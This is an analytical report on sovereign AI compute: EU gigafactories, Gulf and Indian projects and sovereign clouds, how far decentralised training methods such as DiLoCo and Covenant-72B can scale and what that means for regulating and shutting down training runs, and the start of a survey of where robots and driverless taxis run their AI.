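No gigafactory exists yet. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the tender had attracted no bids by October and that the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December. In November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 to let governments complete their budget procedures. Vodafone and the German hosting company Ionos then left a consortium led by the builder Hochtief, according to *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026), citing Handelsblatt. Contracts are expected in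 2027 and operation within 18 months of signature, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, so some sites might not open until 2029.

Money is part of the problem. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more, but the EU has committed only €1 billion to all seven together. Another €4 billion depends on its next budget. Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. The public money pays for computing time, so the consortium building each gigafactory has to finance construction itself and find other customers for most of the capacity. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, thinks the tender promises too little use of the machines.

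Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich is full. It opened in February 2026 without public money, and its customers include Siemens and Daimler Trucks. Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the company is spending nearly €250 million to double the number of chips, which will bring the site to 20 megawatts. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that could power about 25,000 H100-equivalents, the size of a medium gigafactory's first phase. European demand evidently exists at that scale, but one full site is weak evidence that demand would fill seven sites, each three or four times as big.

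Europe also already has a public supercomputer running, JUPITER in Germany, with the computing power of about 24,000 H100s. If it did nothing else and achieved 40% of its peak speed, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months.

### Stargate UAE and Humain

The Gulf states are planning much larger sites. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power, the first stage would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents and the full cluster about 1.2 million.

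On the six questions, Stargate UAE is sovereign mainly in its location. The UAE can inspect the site, tax it and cut its power, which gives it much more control than it has over a data centre in Texas. But American companies would run the machines, American courts could compel those companies, and the US government could block the next shipment of chips. OpenAI could train a frontier model there, but the UAE would need OpenAI's or Oracle's cooperation to do so, unless it seized the site and found people able to run it.

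Humain, in Saudi Arabia, has a better claim to local control. The state's Public Investment Fund launched it in 2025, and the oil company Aramco has a minority stake, according to theCUBE Research. It is building its own data centres, models and applications. Humain can own and run the chips it buys without US permission, but it needs American approval to expand. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (about 88,000 H100-equivalents), subject to security and reporting conditions.

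Announcements like these are weak evidence of how many chips are running. Analysts should record land, power contracts, export licences and delivered chips separately, because each can lag behind the plan. For example, a company may announce a gigawatt of capacity while it has chips for a tenth of that.

### India's subsidised GPUs

India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, mainly subsidises access to chips owned by private companies, most of them Indian. The companies rent the chips to start-ups, universities and public bodies. In late 2025 the Indian government said about 38,000 GPUs were available through the programme. They are of several kinds, mostly from Nvidia, and are spread across many sites, so they couldn't all be used for one large training run.

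This arrangement does well on location, ownership and law. A foreign government would have trouble ordering an Indian company to hand over data or drop an Indian customer. India still depends on American chipmakers, but the programme has bought from more than one of them. That offers some protection if a commercial dispute arises with one supplier, but none against a US export ban.

India's sovereign compute can support training on a modest scale. In 2025 the government allotted 4,096 H100s for six months to Sarvam, an Indian developer of language models. At 40% utilisation, they would deliver about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk but is less than 3% of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. That may be plenty for a model that handles Indian languages well.

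### Sovereign clouds from American companies

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the hyperscalers' sovereign clouds into three types. In the simplest, the American company owns and runs everything and adds controls on where data goes. In the second, a local company runs the cloud on the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's. In the strictest type, local staff with security clearance manage a separate installation, which is sometimes disconnected from the internet.

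Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these types. S&P Global (2026) reports that it opened in Brandenburg on January 15, 2026, and is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other regions. Only staff living in the EU operate it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the planned cost at €7.8 billion.

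The staffing rules let Amazon's European employees keep the service running in practice, and perhaps resist an improper request, but the parent company is still American. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Amazon's structure gives a narrower legal shield than the French partnerships do. They also note that Amazon and Microsoft have promised to contest any order to suspend services in Europe, which is an implicit admission that such an order could reach them. The French partnerships are better protected against data demands, but they too need software from Google or Microsoft. If updates stopped, security holes would go unpatched and the services would become steadily harder to run safely.

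Amazon doesn't publish how many AI chips the cloud contains, but the €7.8 billion budget sets an upper limit. At Abilene's cost per chip, it would buy somewhat more than 250,000 H100-equivalents. The real number must be far lower, because the money also has to cover buildings, ordinary servers and storage.

### Comparing the projects with a record run

A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs about 275,000 H100s for 100 days. The table lists capacities in H100-equivalents and uses this requirement as the benchmark.

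| Project | Operating | Announced, required or authorised | Share of the chips for a record run |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | | 9% |
| One large EU gigafactory | None | 40,000, then 100,000 | 15%, then 36% |
| All seven EU gigafactories | None | 220,000, then 600,000 | 80%, then 218% |
| Stargate UAE | Unclear | 240,000, then 1.2 million | 87%, then 436% |
| Humain | Unclear | 88,000 authorised in 2025 | 32% |
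| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs of mixed types | | At most 14% if all matched an H100 |
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Open, AI capacity unpublished | | Unknown |

The seven gigafactories would have enough chips for a record training run only if they worked together across at least seven countries and turned away their other customers. Stargate UAE is the only project in the table that could handle such a run at one site, but it is also the project where foreign companies would have the most control over the machines.

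Frontier training runs will have grown by the time the gigafactories open. If their compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a record run in September 2028 will use 25 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's, equivalent to nearly 7 million H100s running for 100 days. A large gigafactory's first 40,000 H100s would be about 0.6% of that. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because a consortium can install more than the minimum and nobody knows whether training compute can keep growing so fast. Still, closing the gap would take a much larger budget.

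### What success would change

Even if Europe built all its planned gigafactories, their combined minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents would lower the American share of world compute only from 72% to about 69%, based on the 16 million running at the end of 2025. Lowering it to 60% would take an additional 3.2 million outside the United States, more than five times that minimum. Because the American stock is also growing, the actual effect would be smaller. The Gulf projects could have a larger effect if they reach their planned size.

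Control over particular sites could change much sooner than shares of world compute do. When a European or Saudi company replaces an American cloud as operator, the United States can no longer have a training run there halted at once. It can still refuse to supply more chips, but that takes longer to have an effect. The loss is serious for a government trying to stop a dangerous training run next week, but matters much less for one trying to influence where frontier models come from over several years.

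An agreement between the United States and China could, in theory, cover 82% of the world's AI compute. If the share of all other countries doubled from 18% to 36%, the same agreement would cover 64%, and a developer who disliked its rules would have many more places to go. International agreements would then have to include more governments.

Local regulators would gain the most. EuroHPC JU requires gigafactories to screen their final users, including those who rent through a hyperscaler. It also requires a public body to approve foreign customers whose access might raise security concerns before they can sign up. These requirements resemble the know-your-customer checks that US law has never imposed on American clouds. European regulators could also use a gigafactory's billing records to check some of the figures developers report under the AI Act.

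The same argument is less comforting where the state owns the provider. The Saudi government would supervise a company owned by its own investment fund. Other governments could inspect only by invitation. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Freedom House classes the UAE as "not free", so a local regulator with more power over compute won't necessarily use that power to protect the public.

### Resilience or duplicate capacity

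Spending on sovereign compute is easiest to justify when the goal is a fallback. Portulans Institute, in *Programmable Sovereignty*, argues for a deliberately small amount of pooled compute, enough to make a country's rules credible and its dependence reversible. A country without a fallback may have to give way when a foreign supplier refuses to follow its rules.

That fallback may need fewer chips than politicians think. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, which JUPITER's 24,000 H100-equivalents could supply in about five days if they matched DeepSeek's chips in practice. If American companies withdrew their models, a country with a machine of that size would lose access to the best ones, but it could still run openly released models for its hospitals and ministries.

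Waiting for the hyperscalers to build locally has also become riskier. TeleGeography's *What to Know About the Cloud and Data Centers in 2026* reports that providers launched more than 40 new cloud regions in 2019 and only 16 in 2025, as they moved spending to huge AI clusters in the United States and Europe. A country elsewhere may have to pay for its own site or go without one.

Critics reply that much of this spending buys more of the same American technology at a higher price. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites an index of more than 130 national sovereign AI projects, most of which are infrastructure, with Nvidia's chips in about half. Switching from Nvidia to another chipmaker means rewriting a lot of code, so buying a complete system from Nvidia can deepen the dependence it was supposed to reduce. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Nvidia earns about $30 billion from sovereign AI. That is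 roughly what the Abilene cluster cost, but it comes from customers in dozens of countries, few of which could have bought enough to train a frontier model.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu note that attracting data centres improves a country's security of supply but uses local energy, water and land. CSIS argues that countries can pursue sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud, and Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, warns the EU against restricting foreign services while the gap between frontier models and their alternatives is widening. That warning is a good argument against banning American clouds, but it is less persuasive against keeping a modest reserve of sovereign compute alongside them, because a reserve doesn't require anyone to give up the better service.

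The two sides disagree partly because they have different purchases in mind. A site of 25,000 H100-equivalents with local staff, a local owner, spare parts and its own copies of good open models would keep working for years after a cut-off. A much bigger site that relies on American companies for closed models and the software to run them might stop the same day. Governments could find out which kind of site they have bought by disconnecting it from its foreign suppliers for a week and seeing what still runs, preferably before they sign a contract for another.

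## Estimating how much training can leave the large clouds

Training can leave the large clouds in three ways. A developer can build its own data centres. One organisation can train a model across several distant data centres (distributed training). Or many independent participants can pool their chips over the internet (decentralised training). Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates often confuse the last two, although they differ greatly in who controls the chips.

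Much of the world's frontier training already happens in developers' own data centres. Distributed training also works, but mainly helps companies that are already big. Decentralised training is still tiny. As of March 2026, its largest run had used about 1/2,000 of the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra.

### Building instead of renting

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about half of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, and most of that compute came from their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic could also afford to buy their own machines. At Abilene's cost per chip, the 275,000 H100s for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would cost about $8.5 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Land and power are harder to get than money, but Abilene was running training jobs about 15 months after construction began.

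Nearly all frontier training could therefore leave rented clouds within a few years. A move to developers' own sites is the least troubling route for a regulator, because those sites would be just as large and visible. The regulator would lose the cloud provider's records but would still know which sites to inspect.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Frontier developers combine several kinds of parallel training. The simplest is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every batch, the copies must average their proposed weight changes so that they all start the next batch with the same weights.

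Chips inside a data centre exchange results quickly, over links of hundreds of gigabits a second. Ordinary internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times less, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora*. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, the chips take 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to exchange results over the internet, so they do useful work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

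Large models would take far longer to train. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the model needed about 235,000 of them, so training would take roughly 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each copy trains alone for a while before the copies compare notes. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the method, which repeats the following round:

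1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything the copy learned in that round, and later versions compress it heavily before sending it.
4. The sites average their differences and use the average to update the shared model.
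5. Every site replaces its copy with the shared model and starts again.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

change at a site = weights at the start of the round − weights at the end

new shared weights = old shared weights − outer step size × (average change, adjusted for momentum)

Suppose that one weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The two decreases average 0.08, so plain averaging would make the new shared weight 0.92. Momentum carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, the new shared weight will probably be a little below 0.92. The DiLoCo paper reports that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

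In the example from Kryś and colleagues, exchanging results every 500 steps instead of every step raises the share of time the chips spend on useful work from 6.25% to 97%.

Two later versions deal with other delays. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues, which avoids peaks in traffic. The sites still have to keep pace, so one slow site holds up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes that constraint. A central program collects changes from whichever sites are ready, gives more influence to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the updated weights. A site that breaks down can rejoin later.

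### What is lost as the copies drift apart

DiLoCo isn't mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Between exchanges, each copy of the model adapts to its own data, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. The copies drift further apart the longer they train between exchanges, and averaging works less well with more copies.

Epoch AI takes its measure of the loss from research by Charles and colleagues (2025). Going from one copy to eight costs as much quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in copies costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for *N* copies is

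1.5^(log N / log 8)

This gives 2.25 for 64 copies and about 6 for 10,000. The figure for 10,000 is extrapolated far beyond small tests, so it is useful mainly as a warning.

Google's tests look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters, or weights, on a trillion tokens, using eight copies of it. It averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on vision benchmarks, against 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. Results were also close at 2 and 9 billion parameters. These averages don't contradict the factor of 1.5, because a third less effective compute may move a benchmark score by only a point or so. Kryś and colleagues cite the same research by Charles and colleagues for the more hopeful finding that DiLoCo works better as models grow and sometimes beats ordinary training. Companies can probably accept the loss when joining a handful of large sites,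 but it matters much more when joining thousands of small ones.

### Google's test across four regions

In April 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States using Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between regions carried 2–5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can handle. Training was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

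In a simulation with eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second and ordinary data parallelism needed 198. In real training, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data parallelism.

Google's main reason for doing this is reliability. In an ordinary run, a single broken chip can stop all the others. Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 H100s, was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. According to the announcement, Decoupled DiLoCo spends 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. That comparison favors Decoupled DiLoCo because it assumes 1.2 million chips and a conventional system that can't continue without the broken ones. In the full paper, a system that can continue reaches 58%. With 150,000 chips, which is closer to what developers use today,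 the figures are 98% and 88%.

A gain of ten percentage points on a cluster of that size is still worth a lot of money. Google can also add older chips or any that are idle elsewhere in its fleet. When it doubled the number of copies for part of a smaller run, total training time fell by a quarter with no clear loss of quality.

Companies also have reason to spread a training run across several sites because of the power it needs. According to Kryś and colleagues, the largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and might need 5 gigawatts by 2030, which few places can supply. By 2025, OpenAI and Google had trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither has said how far apart the centres were.

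Distributed training therefore makes single sites less important but does little to reduce the hyperscalers' control of compute. It could also help mid-sized owners, such as the consortia behind the EU's planned gigafactories, train a model together, provided they had enough chips between them.

### Covenant-72B

The strongest evidence for decentralised training comes from Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. They trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part. At six operations per parameter per token, the run took about

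6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a 2,000th of Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The organisers counted work from at most 20 participants in each round, and the average was 16.9. At least 70 took part over the run. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 chips, or about 400 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra.

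The peers used SparseLoCo, a method derived from DiLoCo. Each trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results with the others, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model a seventh of the size.

Compression made this possible. SparseLoCo divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rough value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 bits to 64 × 14 bits, a factor of 146. Each peer keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

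The reported connection speeds are harder to believe. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Even after compression, each peer must send about 2 gigabytes and download about 37 gigabytes from the 19 others. At 500 megabits a second, the download alone takes ten minutes. Finishing it in 70 seconds would take about 4 gigabits a second, which would fit if the limits were really in mega*bytes*. In that case, Covenant's peers had connections about as fast as those between Google's regions, and the run is weak evidence about training over home broadband.

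Because strangers could join, the organisers also had to detect useless or dishonest work. A validator program tested whether each peer's changes improved the model on a small sample of data. A peer got a negative score if its changes helped more on random data than on its assigned data, since it had probably copied someone else's work. Peers with good scores earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

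The finished model did about as well as two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.5% for LLM360's K2 and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and public training data have improved a lot since then, so better data could easily hide a loss in performance from decentralised training. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

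### Smaller machines and reinforcement learning

Avraham and colleagues used much less powerful hardware: 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, connected over the internet. Their system, Agora, trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Training continued even though machines left the network 607 times. However, the network was only 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, so it needed about 1.6 times as much hardware for the same work.

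Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts at a problem, and the machines that do this send back text and scores rather than changes to every weight. Kryś and colleagues say a model may generate 1,000 times for each update. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

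INTELLECT-2's results were less impressive than its engineering. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmarks on which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralisation. Prime Intellect was founded to promote decentralised training, but it used a conventional cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, evidently because that was more practical.

### When decentralised training might catch up

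Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised runs have grown 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four every year. Starting from the gap between Covenant-72B and GPT-6 Astra, catching up would take

log 2,000 / log 4 ≈ 5.5 years

Five and a half years from Astra's release in September 2026 is early 2032. Epoch AI also estimated five and a half years, but counted from December 2025, so the naive date has become about nine months later in nine months.

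The recent runs show why this date shouldn't be trusted.

| Run | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 16,000 times |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3,300 times |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2,000 times |
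| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 36,000 times |

The record for decentralised training grew about eightfold in the 15 months between INTELLECT-1, at the end of 2024, and Covenant-72B. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as the frontier, so decentralised training would never catch up at that pace. At tenfold a year, catching up would take 11 years. The 20-fold rate owes a lot to the early years, when projects started from almost nothing and one good idea could multiply their size.

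The trend would also have to continue far past any plausible supply of chips. After five and a half more years of fivefold growth, a frontier run would use about 6.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI looks for a ceiling in two earlier networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days that comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, around the size of GPT-4's training run. Even this may be too generous, because protein simulations need much less communication than training does.
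- Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. Its chips can't train models, but the same money would buy a gigawatt data centre able to complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is three times the size of Astra's run and a 2,000th of what the naive calculation requires.

At today's prices, a network 2,000 times as expensive as Bitcoin's would cost more than $60 trillion. Nobody will spend that much on a conventional data centre either, so the growth of frontier training has to slow too. If it slows before the growth of decentralised training does, a decentralised network much smaller than the $60 trillion one could catch up.

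Two of Epoch AI's estimates need correcting. The first puts the speed of Covenant's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed the whole run would have taken six days. The batch sizes in Lidin and colleagues' paper imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI also thinks that runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the current pace could last 3 to 6 years. But at the current pace of 20-fold a year, runs would grow that much in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The estimate of 3 to 6 years fits fourfold annual growth, which is the rate at which the gap with frontier training is closing.

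Even so, Epoch AI's main conclusion looks right. Decentralised training can get much bigger, but its developers probably won't reach the frontier this decade. They are more likely to run short of chips than of bandwidth.

### Effects on detection, shutdown and power

Kryś and colleagues don't expect these methods to displace the largest owners of chips. Any method that helps strangers train a model together also helps Google link its data centres, and Google has far more chips to link. The methods don't reduce the total compute a model needs, and Agora's efficiency suggests they can increase it. Chip export controls therefore remain useful. Kryś and colleagues suggest that these controls could focus more on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers.

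Training on scattered machines is harder to detect because it lacks the big buildings and power supply that make a large site easy to spot. Rules that depend on cluster size may weaken as a result. Epoch AI points out that where enforcement relies on large data centres, decentralised training limits which models a rule can reach. Covenant-72B is evidence that models trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, may already be out of reach.

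Shutting down a run could become harder still. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer network in which the machines coordinate among themselves and replace any that leave, so no single company could switch it off. As of 2025, they knew of no training system that was this decentralised. The 2026 runs weren't either. Covenant's organisers chose the training data and changed the settings partway through, a validator decided whose work counted, and the peers exchanged their changes through one company's online storage. In Agora, a single program admitted new machines. A court order to the organisers would probably have stopped either run.

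Agora also splits the model so that each participant holds only part of it. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own the model together and share in its value, and they say no single party ever has all the weights. If models were normally trained this way, a regulator might find nobody who could hand over the finished model for testing or delete it. In the Pluralis-8B run, however, Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, hosted the services that saved copies, so it could presumably have reassembled the model.

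Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. Collectively owned models could reduce people's dependence on a few companies, and owners of private data, such as car sensor records, might contribute to training if the data never left their machines. So far, though, power has spread only a little. A Covenant peer needed eight B200s, which a small company could afford but most individuals could not. The network open to consumer GPUs produced a much smaller model.

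Better algorithms may spread dangerous capabilities sooner than bigger networks do. If the algorithmic gains of 3- to 60-fold a year that Barnett cites carried over fully to decentralised training, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match GPT-6 Astra without the network growing, in about seven years at the slow rate and under two at the fast one. The fast rate is hard to believe, since some improvements work only at large scale and companies keep many improvements secret. But for a regulator worried about a fixed level of ability, algorithmic gains are a more serious problem than the possibility of decentralised training reaching the frontier.

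### The responses Barnett proposes

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers what a government that had banned training above a certain threshold would need if distributed training made dangerous models possible on small, unmonitored clusters. He suggests first limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. This makes sense for DiLoCo, because every site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. If that limit wasn't enough, the government could start monitoring smaller clusters, which would be more difficult and intrusive. It could also ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, though Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the internet providers.

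His broader recommendations are for governments to act on now, before they need any of this:

- find existing stockpiles of AI chips and make new chips report their location, through a tamper-resistant mechanism that owners can't switch off
- limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from clouds instead
- keep chipmaking concentrated, and control exports of the equipment for it
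- pay for research on telling training from inference
- require developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of hardware
- start sharing information with China about data centres and AI progress.

Tracking new data-centre chips is the most useful of these measures against decentralised training, because it works regardless of how owners later connect the chips. It would cover Covenant's B200s, which came from Nvidia, as all B200s do. It would do little about consumer GPUs like Agora's, which are already in millions of homes, but so far Agora's have trained only a small model.

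Moving small buyers to the cloud would also work, but it would send their money to the large providers and take chips away from the people who might build an alternative.

Barnett's plan for a ban would also restrict research into distributed training. That restriction looks much less practical. DiLoCo has been public since 2023, and Google keeps improving it for ordinary engineering reasons. A restriction would hinder that work without withdrawing anything already published.

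Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance, and he classes advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. This is a good argument for tracking chips now, but a weaker one for having internet providers monitor their customers' traffic while the largest decentralised run is 2,000 times smaller than the frontier. A decentralised run of 10^25 FLOP would be a reason to reconsider that monitoring. If decentralised runs grow 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach that size in spring 2027. At fivefold growth, they would reach it in early 2028.

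## Mapping where robots and vehicles run AI and who can govern them

The maker of a robot or driverless taxi trains its AI model on ordinary AI chips in a data centre, then installs it on a much smaller chip inside the machine, which can do most of its work without the data centre. Stopping the training therefore has no effect on machines already in use, though the government where they operate can order them off the road. Different countries hold the power over training and the power over machines in use. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, while China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025 and makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots.

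### What happens in the data centre and in the machine

The usual cycle has five steps:

1. A company collects examples, such as driving records or recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control.
2. It trains a model on them in a data centre, often adding practice in simulation. The robotaxi company Pony AI uses reinforcement learning in simulated traffic to get beyond the limits of human driving data, according to Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Baidu trains its taxis in a simulated road environment called Apollo World, as Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) reports.
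3. The company shrinks the model until it runs fast enough on the machine's own chip.
4. The machine runs the model many times a second on data from its cameras and other sensors.
5. The machine sends back selected recordings, often of situations it handled badly. The company trains on these and sends the fleet an update.

The fourth step has to happen on board because a distant server would respond too slowly. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 metres in a fifth of a second, so it can't wait that long for a command to brake. Delay matters less for other functions, and some work only while the machine has a connection.

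| Function | If the connection fails |
|---|---|
| Braking, steering, balancing, grasping | Continues |
| Following a route | Continues, with older maps and traffic data |
| Conversation and planning of long tasks | Stops if the model is in the cloud, continues if a smaller one is on board |
| Help from remote staff | Stops |
| Bookings and payments | Stop |
| Returning recordings, receiving updates | Wait |

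Driverless taxis still rely on remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at dark traffic lights. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Cutting a taxi fleet's connection would probably halt the service fairly soon, whereas a factory robot that lost its connection would keep welding.

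### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. Factories had 5 million in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, but the total grew by only about 410,000 because old robots went out of use.

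| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 59% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 6% |
| Japan | 36,219 | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 4% |
| India | almost 10,500 | 2% |

These figures are for annual installations. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's installed stock at about 2 million robots, based on the previous year's edition. That was a little over 40% of the world's stock at the time, so China's share of the stock will keep rising if it keeps installing 59% of new robots.

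China ranks much lower on robots per worker. The Robot Report, citing IFR figures, puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, behind the United States, Germany (449) and South Korea (1,220).

Most of these machines are robotic arms that repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI, so the figures are better evidence of where factories could adopt AI-controlled robots than of where they already have.

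### Humanoid robots

The market for humanoids is tiny by comparison, but they are closer to what people usually mean by embodied AI. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to data from the market-research firm Counterpoint cited in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

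| Maker | Share of shipments, third quarter of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 26.1% | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 19.8% | 3,200 |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | 850 |
| Galbot | 5.0% | 800 |
| All others | 15% | 2,400 |

All five named companies are Chinese. American makers are far behind. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, out of more than 13,000 worldwide.

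Analysts' counts of humanoid robots vary a lot. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the number at just over 22,000, IDC at nearly 25,000 (reported in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1*, 2026), and Smart Analytics Global at 19,100 (reported by GDN Online). Many of these estimates depend on the makers' own statements.

Counts also depend on whether they cover where robots are made or where they are sold. Smart Analytics Global finds that Chinese companies made over 97% of the total. IDC attributes 78% to China, apparently meaning robots sold there, which would leave roughly a fifth for export. But IDC also gives AgiBot over 45% of the Chinese market, which is possible only if nearly all of AgiBot's 8,600 robots stayed in China. Some were likely exported, so the 78% is probably a rough figure.

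Few of these robots do factory work. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown for the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Counterpoint's forecast of more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 is plausible, since makers need to ship only another 12,000 in the last quarter to reach it.

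### Driverless taxis

Operators announce cities and fleets long before they have them, so the table separates what was on the road from what companies planned.

| Operator | Vehicles | Where | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 (October 2026) | 15 US metropolitan areas | 20,000 by the end of 2027, and ten countries abroad |
| Pony AI | 2,768 (30 September) | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and others; trial with invited passengers in Zagreb | 3,500 by the end of 2026, and over 4,000 abroad under negotiation |
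| WeRide | Over 1,800 (31 July) | 13 countries | |
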